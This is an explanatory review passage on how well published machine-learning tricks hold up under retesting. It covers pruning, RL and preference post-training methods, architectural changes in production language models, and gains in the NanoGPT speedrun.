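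The comparison with 250 billion tokens is closer. Xu and colleagues conclude that only pruning individual weights keeps an advantage over training from scratch when both use the same total number of tokens. But in their results, two structured methods, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, also stayed ahead of training from scratch, while SparseGPT with 2:4 sparsity fell slightly behind. Their error estimates for the eight tasks imply an uncertainty of about 0.4 points in each average, and they ran each setting only once, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

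Even with the same total number of tokens, training the large model, pruning it to 4.5 billion parameters and retraining it takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training the small model on all 250 billion tokens, if compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. This favours training from scratch for anyone who would have to train the large model first. But many developers can download a large model for free, and for them the fair comparison is the one with 50 billion tokens each, where pruning did much better.

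### Choosing a method for a given setting

For image classifiers and small transformers, magnitude pruning is a good default if there is enough compute to retrain properly. It helps to prune small or sensitive layers lightly and to tune the learning rate for retraining. Variational dropout may be worth the extra compute for an image classifier that must be extremely sparse.

Wanda and SparseGPT are both clearly better than magnitude pruning for a large language model that won't be retrained. Even when reconstruction is possible, there is little reason to use magnitude pruning, because Wanda prunes an 8-billion-parameter model in about three minutes.

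The hardware may matter more than the score used to choose which weights to remove. Removing individual weights preserves accuracy best, but Xu and colleagues found that it gave no speedup on Google's TPU chips. Recent NVIDIA chips can speed up models with 2:4 sparsity, where two of every four consecutive weights are zero, but not models with scattered zeros. Developers who need a faster model on most hardware therefore have to use structured pruning. Training a small model from scratch is a serious alternative to structured pruning if they can train it on enough tokens.

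## Re-evaluations in reinforcement learning and other branches of machine learning

The retests discussed so far concern how researchers build, pretrain or shrink a network. In 2025, researchers published many new tricks for post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained language model into a useful assistant or problem solver. Others began retesting these tricks within months. Some gains disappeared, some held only for certain models, and a few were large and held up.

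### How post-training works

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers it for the others, and clipping limits how much one update can change these probabilities.

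Most of the tricks change a detail of this procedure, such as the normalization, the clipping limits or the treatment of very long answers. DAPO, a popular method from 2025, combines several such changes.

### Gains measured on thirty questions

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated published models under one set of conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Many papers had measured progress on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 points. When the team changed only the random seed for sampling answers, a small model's scores typically had a standard deviation of 3 to 8 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its score by up to 8 points.

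The table shows some of the models that started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. AIME scores are averages of ten runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 | 48.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 | 48.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 86.6 | 51.5 |
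| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 | 52.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 | 53.0 |

When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the Open-RS models, the reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several benchmarks disappeared. They conclude that only one of nine such models, DeepScaleR, improved robustly. Two of the nine were designed to give shorter answers, so matching the starting model's accuracy was a success for them.

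This verdict is harsher than the numbers justify. One of the team's main charts compares average scores with the spread of single runs, but an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run. FastCuRL's lead over the starting model is about 3.7 standard errors on AIME 2024 and 2.3 on AIME 2025, and its overall average is almost the same as DeepScaleR's. These error estimates cover only the variation from sampling answers, not the variation from repeating the training.

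Reinforcement learning helped more when the starting model had no earlier reasoning training. Oat-Zero, for example, raised the MATH-500 score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to 79.4. But some gains didn't transfer to newer questions. LIMR raised the same model's AIME 2024 score from 20.7 to 30.7, while its AIME 2025 score fell from 8.7 to 7.8.

Supervised fine-tuning did best in this retest. OpenThinker raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 12.3 to 30.5 on AIME 2024 and from 7.3 to 26.0 on AIME 2025. But OpenThinker was trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, so its success doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning is better than reinforcement learning when both have the same information.

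*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO more directly with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model trains on its own correct answers. GRPO beat a tuned version of this method by 8 to 11 percentage points on the same questions, averaged over three seeds. The advantage was about as large when GRPO sampled no more answers than the other method.

A gain of that size is well above the usual training noise. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the average scores of three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs had a standard deviation of about one point. Smaller gains are less reliable. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that GRPO seemed to improve a web-browsing agent by 5.1 points with one seed. Over six seeds, GRPO averaged 49.7 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for the supervised baseline.

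### Improvement from random rewards

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so it can serve as a control. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. A researcher who tested random rewards only on the Qwen model could therefore have reported a real, repeatable gain.

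The paper attributes the result to contamination, meaning that the Qwen model had probably seen the benchmark questions during pretraining. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the training questions instead. If a model already tends to answer mathematics questions correctly, random rewards on a narrow set of such questions can reinforce the correct answers because they are the most common, but random rewards on a broad mixture of prompts degrade the model. The two explanations are compatible, since memorized answers would also be common.

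A low starting score can also make training look more effective than it is. Qwen's base models did much worse when the test used a chat format, so training could raise their scores partly by teaching them the format. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an audit by Chandak and colleagues of seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The seven papers had significantly underreported the untrained models' scores, and the auditors saw no improvement when they compared the trained models with previously published scores for the untrained ones.

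Even a fair baseline may not help if the benchmark is too easy to train for. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the benchmarks' own training questions gave nearly the same scores as training on the test questions, so a better method has little room to score higher.

### Tricks that help only some models

By mid-2025, papers were recommending opposite solutions to the same problems. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, retested several of these solutions in shared code. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in both base and aligned (already post-trained) versions, on easy, medium or hard mathematics questions.

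The effects of most of the tricks depended on the setting. Raising the upper clipping limit helped aligned models but did little for base models and sometimes harmed them. Giving every token equal weight in the loss helped base models, while aligned models usually did better when every answer had equal weight. Ignoring answers that exceeded the length limit helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens but not at 20,000.

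The effect of normalization depended on the difficulty of the questions. If seven of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is only 0.33, so GRPO gives the one wrong answer an advantage of −2.65. On easy questions, dividing by such small standard deviations made training unstable, and omitting the division helped. On hard questions, omitting it made little difference. Liu and colleagues preferred to subtract the group's mean and divide by the whole batch's standard deviation. On base models, combining this change with the equal weighting of tokens beat both GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO.

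The published configuration lists a single seed, and the shaded bands around the accuracy curves show fluctuations within a run, not differences between runs. Large effects, such as training collapse, are more convincing than close rankings. For example, the best clipping limit was 0.32 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.28 for the larger one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

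In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters using a simple recipe of GRPO, fixed settings and just one of the popular tricks, the higher clipping limit. The first model averaged 54.9 percent on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.1 for ProRL-V2, which used nine training stages. The second averaged 64.3, compared with 63.8 for a competing model trained with partial solutions as hints. The researchers estimate that their recipe used at most half as much compute as the competing methods. This assumes that those methods discarded half of their sampled questions, and without that assumption the difference is smaller.

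These comparisons don't isolate the tricks, because the recipes also used different training data, but the ablations test them more directly. Adding DAPO's penalty for long answers lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55 to 50 percent, and then adding a more forgiving answer checker lowered it to 45 percent. In both cases, the model's answers became much less varied, which may have stopped it from finding better solutions. DAPO had reported that the penalty was useful, so its benefit appears not to have transferred to this setting.

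### Faster training or a higher ceiling

A short test can't distinguish a trick that speeds up learning from one that raises the best score a model can reach. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this problem. They fitted each run with the curve

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

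*R* is the share of validation questions the model answers correctly after compute *C*, and *R*₀ is its starting score. *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two hypothetical methods both start at 0.20 with *B* equal to 2. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.60 but takes 2,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. The first leads by 0.44 to 0.40 after 2,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads by 0.58 to 0.50 after 8,000.

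Khatri and colleagues tested changes on a model with 8 billion parameters. Three repeated runs of their final recipe gave an error margin of about 0.02 for the ceiling. Computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond this margin. Two newer loss functions, GSPO and CISPO, also beat DAPO's by a large amount. Three ways of normalizing advantages gave similar results, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding on hard questions.

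Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices and reverted them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Most of these ablations reached about the same ceiling. Higher precision now made little difference, and DAPO's loss matched CISPO's ceiling but learned more slowly. The earlier gains were real, but the changes seem to have fixed overlapping problems, so adding up the gains from separate tests would have overestimated their combined value. The team kept higher precision because it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

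### Preference methods at four model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Several were variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. SGRPO is a variant of GRPO, and SimPO is a variant of DPO.

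| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SimPO was the worst of the preference methods up to 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Li attributes this to model size, but much of the change comes from answer format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7 percent under the strict scoring rule and 62.9 percent under a lenient one. At 7 billion parameters, the lenient rule would lower SimPO's score to about 80.9 percent and raise supervised fine-tuning's to about 80.3 percent, removing almost all of SimPO's lead. The lenient rule can also mark correct answers wrong, so the true difference may lie between the strict and lenient results.

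Li also trained DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. After a Bonferroni correction, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li recommends plain DPO and says that changing the loss function is worth about one point.

The experiment can't rule out larger gains. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for DPO. With five seeds and a standard deviation of about two points, a test this strict would usually miss a real gain of four points. The noise estimate is also doubtful, because a software bug gave many runs the same data order regardless of seed. DPO's standard deviation was 2.3 points in this experiment but 0.6 in a later one with the bug fixed. If the smaller figure is right, ORPO's lead is too large to be due to chance.

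Li did not tune the variants' settings. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO depends strongly on the learning rate and on β, which multiplies the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in the loss. Li set β to 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO in the main comparison. But DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, while SimPO averages them, so for 200-token answers the same β makes SimPO's signal roughly 200 times weaker.

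The two large studies also disagree about particular methods. CISPO was the best loss in the tests by Khatri and colleagues, but in Li's tests at 1.5 billion parameters it scored 5.2 percent, far below the untrained model. Li describes CISPO as a sentence-level method, whereas Khatri and colleagues used a token-level formula. As in the transformer retests, the failure may therefore be weak evidence against the published method.

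### Audits in older fields

Similar audits had appeared in other fields years earlier, including the 2017 retest of LSTMs by Gábor Melis and colleagues. In 2018, Mario Lucic and colleagues tested seven generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones. With enough tuning and restarts, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 GAN paper.

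In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often outperformed six of those. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In 2020, Kevin Musgrave and colleagues studied metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but under fair conditions the improvement was marginal.

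Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2020 that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, an older algorithm, came from extra details in PPO's standard code, such as rescaled rewards and a falling learning rate. The gain was real, but it had been credited to clipping, the technique for which PPO, the forerunner of GRPO, was famous.

### Which fields get audited

These studies can't be combined into one failure rate because they count different things. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues counted methods they could not run, Hochlehnert and colleagues compared trained models with their own starting points, and Li compared variants with a standard method. The closest match to Li's test is the 2026 transformer retest by Zhao and colleagues, since both compared 19 variants with one baseline and applied the same correction. Two transformer variants passed and no DPO variants did, but the noise in Li's test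 was much larger relative to the gains, so this difference doesn't show that DPO variants fail more often.

Researchers also tend to audit fields they already distrust. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite "a growing number of inconsistent empirical claims" as their motive, and Liu and colleagues began with contradictory recommendations. The earlier "sobering studies" that Hochlehnert and colleagues list include work on continual learning, active learning and test-time adaptation, where simple, well-tuned baselines had beaten months of reported progress. An audit that confirmed every published gain would probably attract less attention and might never be published. Some auditors also have their own method to promote, as did Liu, He and Khatri and their respective colleagues.

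Other choices make audits too favourable. Auditors usually pick well-known methods with working code or downloadable models, and these methods have probably survived more scrutiny than the average published method. The pruning audit avoided part of this problem by collecting 81 papers, but it relied on their published numbers. To estimate a failure rate for machine learning as a whole, researchers would have to draw papers at random from many fields, decide in advance what counts as success, and count separately the methods they couldn't get to run.

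## What production models adopted

Auditors mostly retest tricks in small models, because large ones take too much compute. Companies that release large language models provide another kind of evidence through the tricks they adopt. They have good reason to test a trick first, because they lose time and money if it doesn't work.

This testing can take up much of a project's compute. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations while developing SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, according to its *The Smol Training Playbook*. Together with debugging, these took 161,280 GPU-hours, or 58 percent as many as the main training run.

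### Which changes lasted

Hugging Face compares eight open-weight models from developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. All eight build on the 2017 transformer, and seven used AdamW.

The large models of 2026 depart further from the older designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, covers Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters. Moonshot announced K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on its Kimi website.

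| Change | What it does | Status | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Simplifies normalization | Standard | Llama 3, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4 |
| SwiGLU | Adds a gate to the feed-forward layer | Standard, with new rivals | Llama 3, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only some parameters for each token | Standard in the largest models | DeepSeek-V2 to V4, Kimi K2 and K3 |
| QK-Norm | Stops attention scores from growing too large | Common | OLMo 2, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V4 |
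| Rotary positions | Encodes word order by rotating the vectors that attention compares | Long standard, now disputed | DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but not Kimi K3 |
| Grouped-query attention | Shares stored data between attention heads | Standard in smaller models | Llama 3, SmolLM3 |
| Latent attention | Compresses that stored data | Spreading | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Muon | Replaces AdamW for most weight matrices | Spreading | Kimi K2 and K3, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
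| Gated attention | Adds a gate to the output of attention | Spreading | Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, Kimi K3 |
| Linear attention in most layers | Keeps a memory of fixed size instead of every token | Spreading, but MiniMax dropped it | Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, Kimi K3 |
| New residual connections | Widen the residual stream or let layers select from earlier ones | New in 2026 | DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Kimi K3 |
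| Capped attention scores | Limits extreme scores | Disappearing | Gemma 2, but not Gemma 3 |

The older entries agree well with the 2021 retest. RMSNorm, gated feed-forward layers and mixtures of experts did well in the retest. The Evolved Transformer, the Universal Transformer and dynamic convolution did not do well, and none of the models in the table uses them. Developers could have read the 2021 results before choosing their designs, though, so the agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

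Mixtures of experts also have some of the best evidence from a developer's own tests. According to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (charles2530, 2025), a Chinese commentary on the K2 report, Moonshot compared models that activated different shares of their experts. To reach the same loss as a model that activated one expert in 48, as K2 does, a model that activated one in 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute, and a model that activated one in 32 needed 1.15 times as much. Moonshot's K3 activates an even smaller share, 16 of 896 experts, or one in 56.

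### How developers test a change

Hugging Face tested most architectural choices on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens. Each run takes about a day and a half on eight chips. The team changed one thing at a time, then tested the changes that had helped in combination. For some decisions, it trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the amount used in the final run. Moonshot ran some of its ablations for the trillion-parameter K2 on a 3-billion-parameter model.

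Under Hugging Face's rule for these results, a change that hurts a small model can be confidently ruled out for a large one, while a change that helps needs a longer test. This saves compute, but a trick that fails in small models or is badly implemented may never be tested at a larger size.

Qwen's team checked loss, benchmark scores, cost and stability separately, and often got conflicting results. Several ideas looked harmless in pretraining but caused problems later. For example, letting each layer read from only two of four parallel residual streams barely affected the pretraining loss, but the model got worse with further training.

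Qwen also tried removing rotary position embeddings from the full-attention layers. Pretraining results hardly changed, but after post-training the model was much more likely to keep writing without stopping, so Qwen kept the embeddings. The team also dropped batch-size warmup, which DeepSeek-V3 had used to start training with small batches and enlarge them over time. In Qwen's test, warmup did not improve the final result and took 18.8 percent more optimizer steps.

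Teams chose some techniques because they make training more stable, a benefit that a comparison of scores would miss. Gated attention combined with QK-Norm gained only 0.3 points in the retest by Zhao and colleagues, which was within the noise. Qwen's team trained models at four times the best learning rate to provoke the kind of failure that can ruin a large run. Its older design had frequent jumps in loss, while the new one remained stable. In a separate test, a gate in the new residual connections contributed much of the improvement. A similar gate on an ordinary transformer lowered the loss by only 0.002.

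### Hyper-Connections in DeepSeek-V4

Hyper-Connections, which use parallel residual streams, were among the clearest failures of the 2026 retest, although it tested only a reduced version. Zhao and colleagues also write that DeepSeek-V3 used Hyper-Connections, and cite the V3 report from December 2024.

DeepSeek-V4, not V3, uses a form of Hyper-Connections. It uses mHC, DeepSeek's own version of the method, rather than the original. The *mHC* paper (2025) came out a year after V3, and *DeepSeek-V4* lists mHC among the upgrades over V3, describing it as strengthening "conventional residual connections".

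In the original method, each layer updates a set of parallel streams *X* as follows:

*X* ← *BX* + *C* · Layer(*AX*)

*A* combines the streams into one input for the layer, *C* distributes the layer's output among the streams, and *B* mixes the streams. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when many such layers were stacked. Repeated mixing can make the values in the streams grow very large. For example, if there are two streams and *B* has the rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), it multiplies their sum by 1.1. Sixty layers of this would multiply the sum by about 300.

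DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC), requires the entries of *B* to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to 1. With the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the values 1 and 3 become 1.2 and 2.8, and their sum remains 4 after any number of layers. To enforce the constraint, the program makes every entry positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

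Qwen's team tested the idea independently by training mixture-of-experts models on 560 billion tokens. Each model had 25 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token.

| Residual design | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | 1.617 | 50.9% |
| mHC, four streams, same weights for every token | 1.596 | 52.5% |
| mHC, four streams, weights that depend on the token | 1.594 | 54.5% |
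| Gated Residual, Qwen's own design | 1.590 | 54.7% |

Lowering the loss from 1.617 to 1.594 would be equivalent to using about 1.3 times as much training compute if the scaling exponent is 0.05, or about 1.15 times as much if it is 0.1. Making the weights depend on the token hardly changed the loss but added two points to the benchmark average, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have underestimated its benefit.

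The ablations also suggest why the retest's version, which lacked the step that combines the streams before each layer, did so badly. Qwen found that improving how a layer reads from the streams helped, while the same improvement to how it writes to them did almost nothing. Mixing the streams with each other added little once the reading and writing were good enough, so Qwen removed *B*, which also avoids the instability that DeepSeek had to control.

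### Attention residuals in Kimi K3

Attention residuals did even worse in the retest, about six points below the baseline at both model sizes. Moonshot, which invented them, has nevertheless built its largest model around them.

An ordinary residual connection adds up the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight. As *Depth Memory* (2026) explains, attention residuals replace this sum with a weighted average. If *v*ᵢ is the output of layer *i* and *q* is a learned vector belonging to the current layer, the weight of *v*ᵢ is

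αᵢ = *e*^(*q* · Norm(*v*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ *e*^(*q* · Norm(*v*ⱼ))

The full method must keep every earlier layer's output in memory. A version that uses less memory sums the outputs within each block of layers and selects among the blocks.

Qwen's team also tested this method in a model with 28 layers. The loss was 1.789 with the ordinary design, 1.770 or 1.773 with the block version, depending on the block size, and 1.762 with the full version, which matched Qwen's Gated Residual. The retest found the opposite, but its models had 24 and 28 layers, so a lack of depth can't explain the difference.

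The retest divided the scores by the square root of the layer width, a step missing from the formula in *Depth Memory*. This makes the weights more equal, but it probably didn't cause the failure by itself. If *q* is zero, all the weights are equal, and each layer receives the average of the earlier outputs instead of their sum. Each layer also normalizes its input, which removes the difference in size between an average and a sum, so the model behaves like an ordinary transformer. Nearly equal weights should therefore have left the retest's model close to the baseline, and some other difference in the code or training is a more likely cause of the six-point drop.

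Moonshot's reported gain for attention residuals is moderate, at 1.25× in a model with 48 billion parameters, according to BestHub's *Kimi’s Attention Residuals Swap a Decade-Old Residual Trick*. Qwen's results for the block version would correspond to a similar multiplier, about 1.2 with an exponent of 0.05. Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that attention residuals add about 4 percent overhead to training K3 and 2 percent to running it.

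Both methods therefore look like false negatives in the retest. Zhao and colleagues wrote that some of the methods that failed might become useful in larger models. But Qwen's models activated only about as many parameters per token as the larger models in the retest had in total, so implementation may matter at least as much as size.

### Muon in trillion-parameter models

Muon was the exception in Hugging Face's list, where only Kimi K2 used it. Since then, DeepSeek and Qwen have adopted it, and Moonshot has kept it for Kimi K3. *Inside GLM-5*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, describes a variant in the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. Moonshot's continued use of Muon is stronger evidence than its first use, because by then the company had seen the results of a full run.

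In large runs with Muon, the scores inside attention could also grow until training became unstable, so Moonshot added QK-Clip to limit them. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the model then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss. DeepSeek instead normalized the vectors that attention compares, and Qwen's model didn't need clipping either. A developer who tried Muon without one of these safeguards might have concluded that it doesn't work in large models.

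Small experiments commonly use 5 rounds of Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration, but DeepSeek uses 10 and Qwen uses 8. Qwen says it chose 8 for stability. K3's training applies Muon to each attention head separately.

*DeepSeek-V4* cites faster convergence and more stable training as the reasons for switching to Muon. Since production models have adopted it, Muon is unlikely to be worse than AdamW at this scale, but without matching AdamW runs we can't tell whether its speedup is 1.1× or 1.4×.

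### Tricks that save memory instead of training compute

Some of the most widely adopted changes do nothing to improve a model's loss. When a model writes text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every attention head. Hugging Face calculates the size of this cache as

2 × bytes per number × tokens × layers × heads × numbers per head

For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B and 8,192 tokens of text, the key-value cache takes 2 × 2 × 8,192 × 80 × 64 × 128 bytes, or about 20 gigabytes, for a single conversation. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share the same keys and values, and reducing 64 sets to 8 shrinks the cache to 2.5 gigabytes.

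Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* reports that grouped-query attention only matched ordinary attention in an ablation at 3 billion parameters, so a retest for better quality would have counted as a failure. Multi-query attention, an earlier and more extreme version, shares one set of keys and values among all the heads. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) notes that researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. Larger models such as PaLM and Falcon later adopted it.

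Developers also reject tricks that improve quality. When Moonshot doubled the number of attention heads in tests for K2, the loss fell by 0.5 to 1.2 percent, according to charles2530. If loss scales with compute to the power of −0.05, that would be worth 10 to 27 percent more training compute, before subtracting the compute used by the extra heads. Moonshot decided against the extra heads because they would have made the model much more expensive to run on long texts.

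Even SwiGLU may be replaced. *DeepSeek-V4* proposes an activation function that needs no exponentials or divisions, because these slow down the chips. Moonshot's K3 already uses a different function, the Sigmoid Tanh Unit. If future models stop using SwiGLU, that won't show that its original gain was false.

### Where developers disagree

Linear attention saves memory differently, by compressing all the earlier text into a fixed-size state, so the computation for each new token doesn't grow with the length of the text. The current designs use it in about three of every four layers and keep full or sparse attention in the rest. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), Qwen has combined a linear method called Gated DeltaNet with gated attention in every generation from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8.

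In Qwen's ablation at 25 billion parameters, this combination averaged 53.8 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9 percent for full attention in every layer. It scored higher on eight of the nine and lower on one coding test. Qwen cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate which component caused each improvement.

MiniMax came to a different conclusion from Qwen. Its MiniMax-01 model used linear attention, but gmagazine reports that the company returned to full attention in M2 and used sparse attention without linear layers in M3. MiniMax's own ablations indicated that mixing linear and full attention harmed reasoning. Both companies' results could be right, since they used different models and training recipes.

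Developers also disagree about rotary position embeddings. Qwen kept them to avoid endless answers, but Moonshot removed them from every layer of K3. Raschka calls K3 the first frontier-level model he knows of without them.

### Copying, bundled changes and secrecy

Five companies may use the same trick without each having tested it separately, because developers adopt methods from one another, and a mistaken choice could spread this way too. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, that model, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has residual connections in the style of DeepSeek-V4 and linear attention from Moonshot. Moonshot then replaced part of the attention in K3.1 Pro with a sparse method from DeepSeek, and DeepSeek took its rule for scaling Muon's updates from Moonshot.

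Some developers test the methods they borrow. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports tests of Moonshot's linear attention, Kimi Delta Attention, against Gated DeltaNet in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Moonshot's method lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. Results like this and Qwen's tests of attention residuals are better evidence for a method than one more adoption, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate the benefits of a competitor's method.

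A successful model is also weak evidence that any one of its parts helped. Moonshot says K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure is the combined effect of attention residuals, Kimi Delta Attention, sparser experts, and better training and data recipes. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat its much larger predecessor on 8 of 14 benchmarks with about a ninth of the training compute, but its team had also changed many things at once.

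The published record also leaves out most of what the leading companies know. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither of those companies publishes a comparable account of how it trains its models. The gap could come from better tricks, better data or more compute, and outsiders can't tell which. If Amodei is right that every frontier company regularly finds new compute multipliers, some of the best may never have appeared in a paper.

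The same companies presumably have many unpublished failed experiments too. Dividing the number of tricks in production models by the number in published papers therefore undercounts both successes and attempts, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than this estimate.

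## Speed competitions and automated search for new tricks

Production models show which tricks developers kept, but seldom how much each one helped. Speed competitions measure the effect of every trick, because entrants publish their code and a time that others can check. They are also the strongest evidence that easy improvements remain. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the time to train a small language model to a fixed loss fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 6.7 seconds in October 2026, on the same kind and number of chips.

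### A race to a fixed loss

Keller Jordan runs the competition through a public code repository, *modded-nanogpt*. Entrants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips to train a network until its loss on unseen text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, is 3.28 or lower. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4 percent. The target comes from Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Entrants can change the architecture, the optimizer and the low-level code, but the model can use only about as many parameters per token as GPT-2 small. Entrants usually start from the last record's code.

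*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025. The table combines the largest of these with some large steps from 2024.

| Change | Time before | Time after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, rotary positions | 45 min | 31.4 min | 30% |
| Muon | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 21% |
| ReLU², QK-Norm and two smaller changes | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 32% |
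| Extra skip connections, momentum warmup, limited output scores | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 24% |
| FlexAttention, a tool for computing attention over selected tokens | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 30% |
| Lower precision in the output layer, changed learning-rate schedule | 204 s | 188.5 s | 8% |
| Learned vectors for pairs of tokens | 104.9 s | 99.3 s | 5% |
| Smaller attention vectors, lower precision in more layers | 73.8 s | 67.8 s | 8% |
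| Large n-gram table, cheaper output layer early in training, fewer layers, other changes | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 41% |
| N-gram hints | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 83% |

Most records are much smaller than these. Brunborg's list has 75 records between January 2025 and the n-gram hints, and the median record cut the time by 1.1 percent. Only four cut it by more than 5 percent. Muon's record was a speedup of 1.26×, close to the 1.3× that Wen and colleagues later measured in small models.

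METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the 77 records set up to March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes. Of the 31-fold speedup by then, ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, ideas that entrants had substantially adapted for 3.0, and ideas invented in the competition for 1.6. Most of the first 20 records updated an old design with known tricks such as rotary positions, ReLU² and QK-Norm. In terms of the overhang debate, most of the gain came from known improvements missing from the starting code, and much less came from new discoveries.

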